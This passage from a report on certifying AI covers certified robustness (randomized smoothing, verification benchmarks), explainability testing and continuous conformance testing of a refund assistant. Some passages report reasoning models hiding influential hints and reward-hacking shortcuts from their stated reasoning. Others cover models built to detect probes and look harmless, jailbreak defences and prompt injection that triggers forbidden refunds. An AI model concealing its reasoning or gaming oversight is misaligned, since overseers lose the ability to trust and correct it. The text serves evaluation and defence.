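*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives a tight guarantee that does not require analysing the network. The method builds a smoothed classifier g from any classifier f. To classify a photograph, g makes many copies, adds random noise to every colour value in each copy, runs f on all of them and returns the most common answer. The noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1.

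Suppose f answers "harmless" for at least a share p of all possible noisy copies, where p is more than a half. Then g also answers "harmless" for every altered photograph within this distance of the original:

> R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all colour values. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and R is about 0.64.

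The formula works because altering the photograph moves the whole cloud of noisy copies, and the old and new clouds overlap. In the worst case, the boundary between f's two answers is flat and at right angles to the movement. A change of length d then lowers the share of "harmless" answers from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. In our example, a change of 0.64 lowers the share from 90 to 50 per cent, at which point g may switch its answer. Cohen and colleagues proved that p and σ alone cannot guarantee a larger radius.

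For a neural network, p has to be estimated, so the formula uses a lower confidence bound on p. In most of their experiments, the researchers ran 100,000 noisy copies of each picture and accepted a 0.1 per cent risk that a guarantee was false. About 90,300 "harmless" answers would then give a lower bound of 0.9.

The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all n copies get the same answer, the laboratory can't conclude that p is 1, only that it is at least α^(1/n), where α is the accepted risk. The largest radius it can guarantee is therefore σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). For σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001, this gives:

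| Noisy copies, all with the same answer | Largest radius |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.17 |

These radii are smaller than they look. A radius of 0.64 covers a change of 163 levels out of 256 to a single colour value, but less than half a level per value if the change is spread evenly over a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. The requirement set out earlier for the skin-lesion classifier allows every value to change by up to 2 levels, a distance of about 3.04. With σ = 0.5, guaranteeing that would take roughly 12 billion noisy copies of each photograph, and the classifier would have to give the same answer for all of them.

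More noise increases the guaranteed radius but makes the pictures harder to recognise. At σ = 0.5, the noise typically shifts a colour value by about half its range. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, ordinary accuracy fell from 67 per cent at σ = 0.25 to 57 per cent at 0.5 and 44 per cent at 1.0. The classifier with σ = 0.25 was correct with a guaranteed radius of at least 0.5 on 49 per cent of the pictures.

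Smoothing works for networks of any size, and a laboratory can apply it without access to their weights because it needs only their answers. But the guarantee covers only the smoothed network, g, so the app would have to run g for every patient. If no answer is clearly the most common, g abstains. In the ImageNet experiments, it abstained on 12 per cent of pictures when it used 100 noisy copies of each, and on 1 per cent when it used 10,000. An attacker can also cause abstentions with changes slightly smaller than the guaranteed radius. If a requirement counts rejected melanoma photographs as missed, such an attack would succeed without changing g's answer.

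### Between proof and attack

The upper bound from attacks and the lower bound from proofs give an interval for robust accuracy. Suppose a laboratory tests a classifier on 1,000 photographs, proves that the classifier labels 400 correctly under every permitted change, and finds that it still labels 550 correctly under the laboratory's best attacks. True robust accuracy on these photographs is then between 40 and 55 per cent.

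The classifier passes on this set if the requirement is 35 per cent and fails if it is 60 per cent. If the requirement is 50 per cent, the laboratory cannot yet decide. It would need another 100 proofs to pass the classifier or another 51 successful attacks to fail it, and it can look for both among the 150 undecided photographs by running the verifier for longer and improving the attacks. The laboratory also has to allow for sampling error. From 400 proofs in a random sample of 1,000, it can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that robust accuracy in the whole application domain is at least about 37 per cent.

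One VNN-COMP benchmark uses networks trained to make proofs easier. The verifier α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 pictures per network. One CIFAR-10 network labelled 83.5 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly. For changes of up to 2 levels, the verifier proved the network robust on 66.0 per cent of pictures and ran out of time on 6.6 per cent, so the true figure is between 66.0 and 72.6 per cent. Across all six networks, the verifier timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 pictures. Those timeouts alone took about 35 days of computing.

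With changes of up to 8 levels, the interval for a network of the same design was narrow, at 35.5 to 36.8 per cent, but its ordinary accuracy was 57.2 per cent. The leading network on the public ranking in 2021 classified 66.56 per cent correctly under the strongest known attack with the same limit. That figure is an upper bound, but unless the true one is far lower, a buyer who insists on a proof gets a classifier that is both less robust and less accurate.

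A proof lets the laboratory conclude more about the skin-lesion classifier. In the earlier example, an attack succeeded on four of 200 photographs of harmless moles, which supported a conclusion about that attack only. If the laboratory had instead proved 196 of the 200 safe, it could conclude with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 5 per cent of such photographs are vulnerable to any attack within the threat model, including attacks not yet invented.

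### What the proof leaves out

Even with such a proof, the medical practice that earns money from referrals could photograph another patient's melanoma, which is a change far beyond 2 levels per colour value. Researchers can define more realistic sets of changes, but they can often prove robustness only for small versions of them. A VNN-COMP benchmark on indoor robots tests whether a classifier gives the same answer when the camera moves. The winner solved 99 of the 100 problems, but the movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees.

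Such a proof also covers only the neighbourhood of one photograph. Each new patient's photograph needs its own proof; otherwise, the clinic has to rely on statistics from the test sample. A proof can hold for a wrong answer, so the laboratory has to know the correct diagnosis before it counts the proof towards robust accuracy.

The proof also covers only the network, and the app may resize and compress a photograph before the network receives it. A limit on changes to the network's input therefore may not match a limit on changes to the uploaded file. Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but phones round their results, which can change a decision very close to the threshold. If the maker simplifies the network to run faster on phones, the proof no longer applies to the version patients use.

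For these reasons, a proof can complement attack tests but not replace them. Buscemi and colleagues include no formal proofs among the activities they list for checking robustness under Article 15.

### Aircraft and other control systems

The objection that the permitted changes are arbitrary is much weaker when a network has only a few, physically meaningful inputs. The ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, take five numbers describing the positions and movements of two aircraft. A property can cover every combination of distance, angle and speed within given ranges, instead of tiny changes to one recorded flight. In VNN-COMP 2026, α,β-CROWN proved 139 of the 186 ACAS Xu properties and refuted the other 47, taking less than two minutes for each. When researchers first checked these properties, some took days and others never finished.

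Verification can also test whether collision avoidance networks are correct, because they are compressed versions of large lookup tables. No such table of correct answers exists for photographs of moles. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes work that checked whether the compression preserved the structure of the tables' advice. The paper also cites a comparison of verification methods for collision avoidance, which found that none was both scalable and complete (able to settle every case given enough time).

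Some properties cover every state a controller can reach within set limits. One VNN-COMP benchmark tests whether a safety condition holds throughout such a range, for control tasks with two to six variables, and the winner solved all 12 problems. Another benchmark tests the stability of a small drone, and the winner solved all 80 problems. This benchmark replaces the drone's physics with a neural network that approximates it, so the proofs apply to a real drone only to the extent that the approximation is accurate.

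Aviation regulators are starting to allow for such evidence. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* reports that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and its American counterpart have issued initial guidance on certifying AI. EASA's concept paper extends the usual V-shaped development process, in which engineers work down from requirements to code and back up through tests, into a W by adding stages for training and verifying the model. The manufacturer Collins Aerospace, which studied formal methods with EASA, contributed a benchmark of networks that predict how much longer an aircraft component will last. The properties to be checked include monotonicity, meaning that the prediction must move in the expected direction when certain inputs rise or fall. Seven tools solved all 62 problems in the benchmark.

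ISO/IEC 24029-2, a 2023 standard, sets out a methodology for using formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. It can help a laboratory organise the work, but the parties still have to decide which inputs the proof must cover and what share of cases the laboratory has to prove.

### Attempts with language models

The refund assistant can receive too many different messages to test them all. If its model uses 50,000 different tokens (the words and word fragments from which it builds text), there are about 10⁴⁷ possible messages of just ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that, in the worst case, a verifier that can only query the model may have to try every message. The paper also rejects simply limiting how strongly a model may react to small changes in its internal numbers. Such limits measure distances between numbers instead of differences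 between texts, become looser with every layer, and prevent the model from focusing sharply on particular words.

Researchers have tried to define sets of inputs that share a meaning. In the safeNLP benchmark, a language model converts a sentence and its paraphrases into points in a 30-dimensional space. A verifier then checks whether a small network gives the same classification to every point in the smallest box containing them. The verifier α,β-CROWN proved 418 of these properties and refuted 662. But an attacker's next paraphrase may fall outside the box, and a counterexample inside it may not correspond to any sentence. The proofs also don't cover the language model that converts the sentences.

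The choice of set can change the result. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tries to extend findings about a model's internal workings from single inputs to neighbourhoods of similar inputs. In a very small language model, two components looked the same when the neighbourhood was a ball of nearby points, but differed when the researchers built it from paraphrases.

SmoothLLM adapts smoothing to text. It makes several copies of a message, randomly changes characters in each and goes by the majority result. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) states SmoothLLM's guarantee, which assumes that an attack always fails once at least k characters of the attacker's added text have changed. From this assumption, one can calculate how often a single altered copy resists the attack. If each copy resists 80 per cent of the time, at least three of five copies will resist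 94 per cent of the time. If each copy resists only 40 per cent of the time, because the attack tolerates more changed characters than assumed, the majority will resist only 32 per cent of the time.

*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) tested two kinds of attack and found that their success declines gradually as more characters change, instead of dropping to zero. It therefore guarantees that an attack fails with at least a given probability, rather than that it always fails. This is more realistic, but the probability comes from known attacks, so the guarantee, like attack testing, may not hold against new ones.

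In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a defence that randomly removes parts of the user's text but keeps the fixed instructions intact. Its guarantee depends on how many tokens the attacker changes. They report that the success rate of one type of attack on the model Llama-3 fell from 84.2 to 1.2 per cent, while the model kept 94.1 per cent of its usefulness on harmless requests. The 1.2 per cent was measured in tests and is not guaranteed. A limit on changed tokens makes sense if an attacker adds a short string to a fixed message, but the shop's customers write the whole message, so a fraudster can replace every word.

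According to *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, practical verification needs inputs structured so that the verifier can cover them without listing every possible text. The shop could create such a structure by having customers request refunds through a form. If the form had ten possible reasons, 366 possible values for the days since purchase and a yes-or-no question about whether the parcel was open, it would allow 7,320 combinations. A laboratory could check them all if a program decided refunds from these fields alone.

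## Measuring explainability

A laboratory tests the classifier's performance by comparing its answers with biopsy results. Testing an explanation would require comparing it with what the output actually depended on, but nobody has a separate record of that for a network with 100 million parameters. The laboratory also needs to know what kind of explanation is required, because the word means different things in different laws and contracts.

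### What the requirement may be asking for

Suppose a clinic's contract requires its skin-lesion classifier to be explainable. The maker could document whose photographs the network learned from and how often it is wrong. It could explain each output, for instance by colouring the part of the photograph that drove the score. Its engineers could study the network's internals to work out which groups of parameters respond to ragged borders. Or the maker could show that doctors can use this information, for example to notice when a score is wrong. Success at one doesn't imply success at another. Good documentation doesn't tell a doctor why a particular mole scored 0.42, and she couldn't use a correct account of the network's internals in a ten-minute appointment.

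The European Commission's *Article 13* gives the AI Act's current text on transparency, which mostly concerns documentation. Besides the accuracy figure, the instructions for use must state the system's purpose and the circumstances known to create risks. They must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". The article does require enough transparency for the clinic to interpret the output and use it appropriately. A maker could argue that a doctor can interpret a score of 0.42 if she knows how many moles with that score turn out to be malignant, even if nobody can say why this mole received it.

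According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to interpret its output correctly, override it, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. The European Commission's *Article 86* gives a person seriously affected by a decision the right to ask the organisation that made it for an explanation of what role the AI system played and what the main elements of the decision were. This right covers most of the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring. A patient would probably not have it if the classifier counts as high-risk only because it is a medical device. None of the three articles requires anybody to understand the network's internals.

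*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. This is a demanding standard, because a loan applicant who is told that her income was a main element in the bank's rejection still can't tell whether the bank used the wrong income figure. The *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025) from Austria's Ministry of Social Affairs includes guidance for companies on responding to requests for explanations.

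The international guidance is ISO/IEC TS 6254, a technical specification published in September 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025). A draft circulated that March (ISO/IEC, 2025) distinguishes transparency, which means giving the relevant people appropriate information about a system, from explainability, which means enabling a given audience to understand the reasons for its behaviour. The same coloured photograph could therefore explain a score to a dermatologist but not to the patient. The draft also separates local explanations, which concern one output, from global explanations of how the model generally works. It offers a taxonomy and a list of methods to help people choose, rather than a pass mark.

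### Deleting what supposedly mattered

Developers most often explain a single output by feature attribution, which gives each input feature, such as a pixel or a mole's diameter, a number for its contribution to the output. To test whether these numbers are faithful to what the output depended on, a laboratory can delete the highest-ranked features and measure how far the model's score for that output falls.

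A computer can't delete a number from a model's input, so the tester has to replace it with another one. A hypothetical model with four features shows how much the choice of replacement matters. The model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results, which gives the mole a score of 70 points.

| Feature | Weight | This mole | Average mole | Points lost if set to zero | Points lost if set to average |
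|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diameter in mm | 5 | 6 | 5 | 30 | 5 |
| Asymmetry | 4 | 5 | 1 | 20 | 16 |
| Border irregularity | 3 | 4 | 1 | 12 | 9 |
| Colour variation | 2 | 4 | 3 | 8 | 2 |

Explanation P ranks the features in the order diameter, asymmetry, border and colour, while Explanation Q ranks them asymmetry, border, diameter and colour. For each explanation, the tester deletes the features in the order given, notes the score after each deletion and averages the four scores. A lower average is better because it means the explanation put the important features first.

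| Explanation and replacement value | Scores after each deletion | Average |
|---|---|---|
| P, zero | 40, 20, 8, 0 | 17 |
| Q, zero | 50, 38, 8, 0 | 24 |
| P, average mole | 65, 49, 40, 38 | 48 |
| Q, average mole | 54, 45, 40, 38 | 44.25 |

P scores higher if deleted features are set to zero, and Q scores higher if they are set to the values of an average mole. Both results are correct, but they use different baselines. A diameter of 6 mm contributes a lot compared with no mole, and very little compared with the usual 5 mm. The doctor probably wants the second comparison, since every patient she photographs has a mole, but a requirement only that explanations be "faithful" doesn't specify it.

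The deletion test can also be circular. Integrated Gradients, a popular attribution method, moves in small steps from a baseline input to the actual one and adds up each feature's effect on the score along the way. For this model, each feature's attribution is its weight multiplied by the difference between the mole's value and the baseline value. The method produces P's ranking with a baseline of zero and Q's with the average mole as the baseline. Each version wins the deletion test that uses its own baseline as the replacement value, so a vendor who can choose that value can determine the result.

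For photographs, the tester might replace pixels with black, grey, a blur or computer-generated skin. Black is a particularly bad choice for a skin-lesion classifier, which may treat a black square as a dark lesion. Some testers reverse the procedure and add features to an empty input, starting with the highest-ranked, to see how quickly the score rises. This insertion test leads to the same conclusions as deletion for the four-feature model because its features don't interact, but features in a network usually do. For example, a network might flag a mole if either its border or its colour looks suspicious. When both do, deleting only one changes nothing, so a tester who deletes each feature separately would conclude that neither matters.

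### Retraining, scrambling and stability

When part of a photograph is covered with a grey patch, the network's score may fall because the picture is unlike its training data rather than because the missing part was important. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019) tried to separate the two effects in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their procedure, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), deletes the pixels that an explanation method ranks highest from every picture in the training and test sets, trains a new network on what is left, and measures the loss of accuracy. Several widely used methods, including the basic form of Integrated Gradients, did no better than choosing pixels at random. Even after random deletion of 90 per cent of the pixels, a retrained network still classified more than 60 per cent of ImageNet photographs correctly.

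ROAR is better suited to comparing explanation methods than to certifying a product. It measures what a new network can learn from the remaining pixels, whereas the clinic wants to know what the network in its app depends on. If the app's network estimates size from diameter alone, and a tester deletes diameter and retrains, the new network can learn to use area instead and lose hardly any accuracy. ROAR would then give a poor score to an explanation that correctly named diameter.

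Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a check that needs fewer resources in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, and compared the coloured pictures before and after. This removes what the network has learned, so an explanation that depends on that learning should change a great deal. Some methods still produced nearly the same picture, because they were mostly tracing the edges of objects, much as a simple edge detector would. If such a method outlined the border of a mole, a dermatologist might well approve, because she looks at the border too, even if the outline did not reflect how the system reached its decision.

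A laboratory can use this check to reject a method, but a pass is weak evidence that the method works, because its picture can change when the network changes and still highlight the wrong part of the input.

Laboratories also test stability, meaning whether similar inputs get similar explanations. If φ(x) is the list of attributions for input x, one measure is

> instability = the largest value of ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖ / ‖x′ − x‖ for any x′ close to x

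where the bars denote the size of the difference. The most stable explanation possible is one that gives the same attributions for every mole, which is useless. And if the score really does jump when the photograph gets slightly darker, a faithful explanation may have to jump as well. It is therefore better to measure the change in the explanation against the change in the output. Forster, Schilling and colleagues, in *AI Assessment in Practice*, include stability relative to the model's outputs among the considerations in their certification scheme.

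### Why nobody has agreed on a threshold

A standard could in principle name one deletion test, fix the replacement value and require a minimum result. Little in the research so far would justify a particular choice.

Explanation methods can give different explanations for the same output of the same model, even when neither method has made an error. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) called this the disagreement problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Metrics for evaluating explanations can also disagree. Quantus, a software toolkit, offers dozens of these metrics, and its developers later built a second toolkit to test them.

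For *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI*, Fresz, Göbels and colleagues (2024) interviewed 15 experts on certification and explanation methods from Germany, Austria and Switzerland. Nearly all thought that explainability is not and will not be truly measurable, or that measuring it will at least require user studies. The researchers recruited the experts from their own networks, so the sample may not represent the field, but the experts do have a professional interest in explanations being useful. Many chose explanation methods for convenience. SHAP, an attribution method, was common because it is free and easy to use, although the interviewees knew of the criticism and doubted its reliability.

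Mathematics sets limits too. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a result that covers both SHAP and Integrated Gradients. It concerns someone who uses an attribution to work out how the model behaves near one input, for example whether the score would rise or fall if the mole were slightly larger. The theorem has these conditions:

- The method is complete, so the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output over the baseline.
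- The method is linear, so if the model just adds up separate functions of the features, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.
- The feature can vary continuously around its present value, and some of the baseline lies outside the range that the question is about.
- The family of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question within that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this, but linear models do not.

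Now take any rule for deciding between two kinds of behaviour, such as a rising and a falling score, from the attribution alone. Sensitivity and specificity are the probabilities that the rule correctly recognises each kind, in both cases for the model on which it does worst. The theorem states that

> specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss, which recognises each kind half the time, does equally well.

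Suppose three models each score a mole using only its diameter. The mole measures 6 mm and the baseline is 2 mm. In model A, the score rises steadily from 0.10 at 2 mm to 0.30 at 6 mm and keeps rising. In model B, it rises from 0.10 at 2 mm to 0.40 at 5 mm and then falls, passing 0.30 at 6 mm. In model C, it is 0.10 at 2 mm and stays at 0.30 between 5 and 7 mm. By completeness, the attribution to diameter is 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 in all three models. A doctor who reads "diameter: +0.20" therefore can't tell whether a slightly larger mole would get a higher score, a lower score or the same one.

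The theorem describes a rule's worst case, and real classifiers may rarely behave like model B. In response to this concern, Bilodeau and colleagues consider models of the form axⁿ − x with a random value of a, and calculate that the attribution at x = 1 has the wrong sign between 25 and 50 per cent of the time. That range holds if the baseline values average zero, but not for every baseline their stated condition allows. With n = 2 and a single baseline value of 0.87, the sign is wrong only about 1 per cent of the time.

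One set of experiments used ten networks trained on each of eight standard datasets, and found the true answers by varying one feature at a time and rerunning the network. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing at telling whether raising a feature would raise the output, and at telling whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. On simple tables of data, some methods that use only the model's behaviour near the input did better. On images, every method tested was close to guessing, but each feature was a single pixel. A doctor looking at a photograph coloured to show which areas affected the output wants to know about a ruler or a border made up of thousands of pixels, and the experiments don't measure how well the colouring shows that.

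*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) adds a limit on ranking features that tend to go together, such as a mole's diameter and its area. Of two equally accurate networks, one might rely more on diameter and the other more on area. No ranking of the two features can be faithful to both networks and also stay the same when the maker retrains. The only way to avoid this conflict is to leave the two features unranked, which makes the ranking incomplete. The limit matters less for a certificate that covers one version of a product, because the ranking only has to be faithful to that version. But a maker who publishes "the most important features" may have to reverse their order after a routine update that leaves accuracy unchanged.

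### Asking about one dependence at a time

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely, then running the model many times to answer it. For the skin-lesion classifier, the question might be whether a ruler beside the mole affects the score. A laboratory can take photographs without a ruler, insert one digitally and compare the scores. If the referral decision changes for none of 300 photographs, the same calculation as for random trials gives 95 per cent confidence that the ruler would change the decision in less than about 1 per cent of cases.

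Fresz and colleagues note that ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, recommends analysing whether a learned component bases its decisions on relevant data rather than artefacts, and that such an analysis can serve as a pass or fail criterion. Like any performance test, a test of this kind has a metric, a threshold and a degree of confidence.

A ruler badly edited into the image may leave traces that the network reacts to. Photographing the same moles with and without a real ruler avoids this but takes more work. More seriously, the laboratory tests only for the dependences it has thought of. It will miss a dependence on the ink marks that surgeons draw on skin, for example, if nobody suspects it.

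Attribution methods are useful here despite their faults. If the colouring repeatedly lands on ink marks, the laboratory may suspect that the model relies on them and can test this by editing the photographs. Interviewees in the study by Fresz and colleagues reported similar success in finding errors in models and checking the models' plausibility during development. *Explainable AI* (2026) goes further and calls explainability a core instrument for certifying and auditing AI systems. It contrasts "trust by performance" with "trust by understanding", and argues that an assessor who understands why a model fails can deal with biases and unsafe behaviour before they do harm.

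That argument is convincing when an explanation reveals a fault, because the laboratory can check the fault independently. It is much weaker when the explanation reveals nothing wrong, because the method may have missed a fault or somebody may have hidden it. Fresz and colleagues warn that a malicious developer can produce almost any explanation they want, even with established methods. For example, some of these methods feed the model large numbers of artificial inputs, and a developer can build a model that detects such inputs and gives harmless-looking outputs for them.

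### Do explanations help people catch errors?

Article 14 concerns what overseers can do, so it seems natural to test them. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) did this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, a series of experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a model. The model used either two features or eight, and participants saw either how it calculated its prediction or only the result. The models were otherwise equivalent. Participants who saw the workings of the two-feature model were better at predicting its output. However, they did not follow its predictions more closely, and participants who could see a model's workings were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes. The researchers suspected that information overload was the cause.

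The participants were not estate agents, and doctors might do better in their own field. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested 457 American hospital clinicians in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. The clinicians made diagnoses from written cases and chest X-rays, and were right 73.0 per cent of the time without AI help. The table shows how their accuracy changed when they saw AI predictions, some of which came from deliberately biased models.

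| Help given | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

The explanations coloured the parts of the X-ray that had supposedly driven the prediction, so an attentive clinician could have noticed the bias. But the explanations recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost, and this gain may have been due to chance.

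The study closest to the clinic's situation is *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024), in which dermatologists used a system that named the features behind its diagnosis and marked them on the picture. Their accuracy rose from about 66 to 72 per cent with plain AI advice, and to about 73 per cent when explanations were added, though this last gain could be due to chance. Their confidence and their trust in the system did increase significantly. Greater trust helps vendors sell such systems, but confidence that grows without accuracy suggests the kind of excessive trust that Article 14 is meant to prevent.

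These studies show that a maker who claims its explanations help doctors catch errors needs to demonstrate it with doctors, though they don't show that explanations can never help. The laboratory could have one group use the app with the colouring and another without it, and count how often each group overrides wrong scores. It would also have to count how often they override correct ones, since doctors who became suspicious of every score would catch many errors but also spoil many good referrals. If doctors override 40 per cent of wrong scores without the colouring and 50 per cent with it, the laboratory needs almost 400 judgements of wrong scores in each group for a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference, and more if each doctor judges several cases.

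Laboratory tests may also make a product look better than it is in practice. Several interviewees told Fresz and colleagues that research on explanations often ignores the mental effort and time they take to use. Physicians typically want an explanation only in particular cases. A doctor who studies every visual explanation during an experiment may ignore them all when busy at work.

### Systems that explain themselves in words

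Users can ask a language model for its reasons, and many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. The refund assistant's vendor might offer this text as the explanation of a refusal. Here too, the explanation is faithful only if it reflects what the decision depended on.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) measures how often a model's stated reasoning mentions what influenced its answer. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions twice, once without a hint and once with a hint at a particular answer, such as a remark that an expert favoured it or attached data that contained it. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, so faithful reasoning ought to mention the hint. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of such cases on average, and DeepSeek's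 R1 in 39 per cent. The researchers also trained models in settings where an unintended shortcut earned the reward. The models learned to take the shortcut more than 99 per cent of the time, but in most of the settings they mentioned it in less than 2 per cent of cases.

Newer models have since replaced both, but buyers can't assume that the problem shrinks as models improve. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that monitorability, or how well an observer can tell what a model is doing from its reasoning, had decreased in GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship. A vendor that moves its assistant to a newer model therefore has to measure monitorability again, even if the new model decides refunds more accurately.

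A tester can adapt the hint experiment to the shop. Suppose they take 500 refund requests and add to each a remark that should make no difference, such as that the customer has many followers on social media. If the assistant changes its decision in 40 cases and its stated reasons mention the followers in 10 of those, its disclosure rate is 25 per cent. With only 40 cases, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 13 to 41 per cent. A better assistant, which irrelevant remarks rarely influence, would produce even fewer cases, so its disclosure rate would be harder to measure. The tester must also run the original requests several times to allow for the usual variation in the assistant's decisions.

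The shop would do better to limit the 40 than to raise the 10, because an assistant that favours customers with many followers breaks the refund policy even if it discloses this. Disclosure matters more for influences that the tester hasn't thought of, because a person reading the reasons might notice something odd.

### What a certificate could require instead

If nobody can set a defensible minimum for the quality of explanations, a certification scheme could instead require developers to use simple, directly readable models wherever possible, as several of the experts interviewed by Fresz and colleagues wanted. The ISO/IEC draft calls such models intrinsically interpretable and adds that a structure of millions of parameters usually isn't. With the four-feature model, for example, an assessor can read the weights and a doctor can check the calculation by hand. The ranking of the features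 still depends on the comparison one chooses, but nobody has to rely on the ranking when the whole calculation is visible.

With photographs, something has to measure the asymmetry and the border first. If a neural network does this, the unreadable part has only moved to an earlier stage. That can still be worthwhile, because a dermatologist can look at the mole and dispute an asymmetry of 5, which she can't do with an internal value in a network. A scheme need not assume that the simpler product is less accurate, and can hold both products to the same performance requirements. If the readable one passes, a clinic gives up little by choosing it. However, the apartment experiments showed that a readable model doesn't necessarily make people good at overseeing it.

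Readable rules suit the shop much better. If a program refuses refunds after 30 days, that rule is the reason for any refusal it produces. Forster and colleagues include a similar idea in the scheme they developed with the certification company CertX. For a decision tree, a model that applies a series of tests, the applicant can list the branches that led to the output. For a linear model, the applicant can name the features with the largest weights once all features are on the same scale.

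For other models, that scheme relies heavily on documentation. The applicant has to identify suitable explanation methods, justify them for the intended audience and document them. An assessor can check this consistently and cheaply, but a maker can document a colouring method well even if it traces edges in the image. Two interviewees in the study by Fresz and colleagues pointed out that certifiers have so far checked whether a manufacturer's evidence matches the standard and assumed that the evidence is correct. When the evidence is an explanation, it may be incorrect even if nobody has acted dishonestly. Documentation is worth requiring for facts that a laboratory can verify, such as the app's accuracy on dark skin. A statement that the app "uses SHAP" gives the clinic almost no basis for judging whether it can believe the colouring.

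Schemes can also leave out explanations. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* assessed only two of the six dimensions in the Fraunhofer catalogue, reliability and fairness. It skipped others, including transparency, partly for lack of time. A clinic might accept that omission for the classifier if the performance evidence is strong enough, because its patients mainly need the referral to be right.

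User outcomes are the most direct evidence of compliance with Article 14, and a scheme could require a trial like the one described above whenever a maker claims that its explanations improve oversight. A maker that doesn't claim this could leave out the colouring, which would be better than selling a display that only raises doctors' confidence. The results would apply to doctors with similar training and patients, so the certificate would have to specify the training and the patient group.

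Where someone has a right to know the reason for a decision, testers need to check that an explanation gives the real reason, as well as whether it improves outcomes. An unfaithful explanation might help a bank's staff make better decisions on average and still mislead a rejected applicant, who would then contest something that played no part in the refusal. Two experts told Fresz and colleagues that explainability is more a social question than a technical one, and that standards bodies are poorly equipped to settle it. That is true of how much an applicant is entitled to know, but a tester can still check whether the stated reason was the real one. If the bank says that an applicant's income was too low, the tester can raise the income in a copy of her application and see whether the decision changes.

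## Running the tests automatically on a deployed system

A laboratory that has tested the refund assistant knows only how it behaved at the time. The vendor may rewrite the assistant's instructions days later, and fraudsters keep trying new messages. Repeating every test by hand would be slow and expensive, so standards bodies, researchers and certification companies are trying to automate the testing.

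In January 2026, ETSI, a European standards organisation, published TS 104 008, a method for continuous assessment. An organisation turns its requirements into metrics and thresholds that a program can read. The program then collects measurements, compares them with the thresholds and reports whether the system conforms. When it announced the method, ETSI (2026) argued that one-off audits are no longer enough for systems that change through updates and retraining. The AI Act does not explicitly require continuous assessment, though ETSI expects future harmonised standards to do so.

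### Finding a security requirement

The shop's main security concern is that text in a customer's message or attachment could trigger a refund that its policy forbids. The shop could base a contract clause on the European standard EN 304 223, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). This standard is separate from prEN 18282, the draft cybersecurity standard for the AI Act.

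Under EN 304 223, the assistant's developers and operators must design it to withstand adversarial attacks and unexpected inputs, and may give it only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function. The operator must test it before deployment and log what it and its users do. The provision closest to the refund problem is that developers should check that the model's outputs do not give users "unintended influence over the system". ETSI's standards use "should" for recommendations and "shall" for requirements, so a vendor could skip this check and still claim to meet every requirement. Using independent security testers is also only recommended.

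EN 304 223 sets no metric or threshold for withstanding attacks, so it leaves the same gap as Article 15. A companion document, TS 104 216, is meant to explain how to evaluate systems against the standard's provisions, but it was still in development in January 2026, according to Wired-Gov. Until such a document sets a metric and threshold, the shop and the vendor have to write the test themselves.

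The provision on permissions is easier to test. If the shop lets the assistant pay up to €100 without staff approval, a program can request a payment of €101 through the assistant's account and check that the payment system refuses it.

### A refund test, part by part

An automated conformance test starts from a requirement in a form that a program can read. ETSI's method links each requirement to its source, a metric, a measurement and a frequency, and the same file that documents these choices also configures the test software. For the refund assistant, the file might contain these invented entries:

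| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | EN 304 223, provisions 5.1.2-2 and 5.2.5-4.1; the shop's refund policy |
| Object | Assistant 2.4 with its instructions, order database and payment code |
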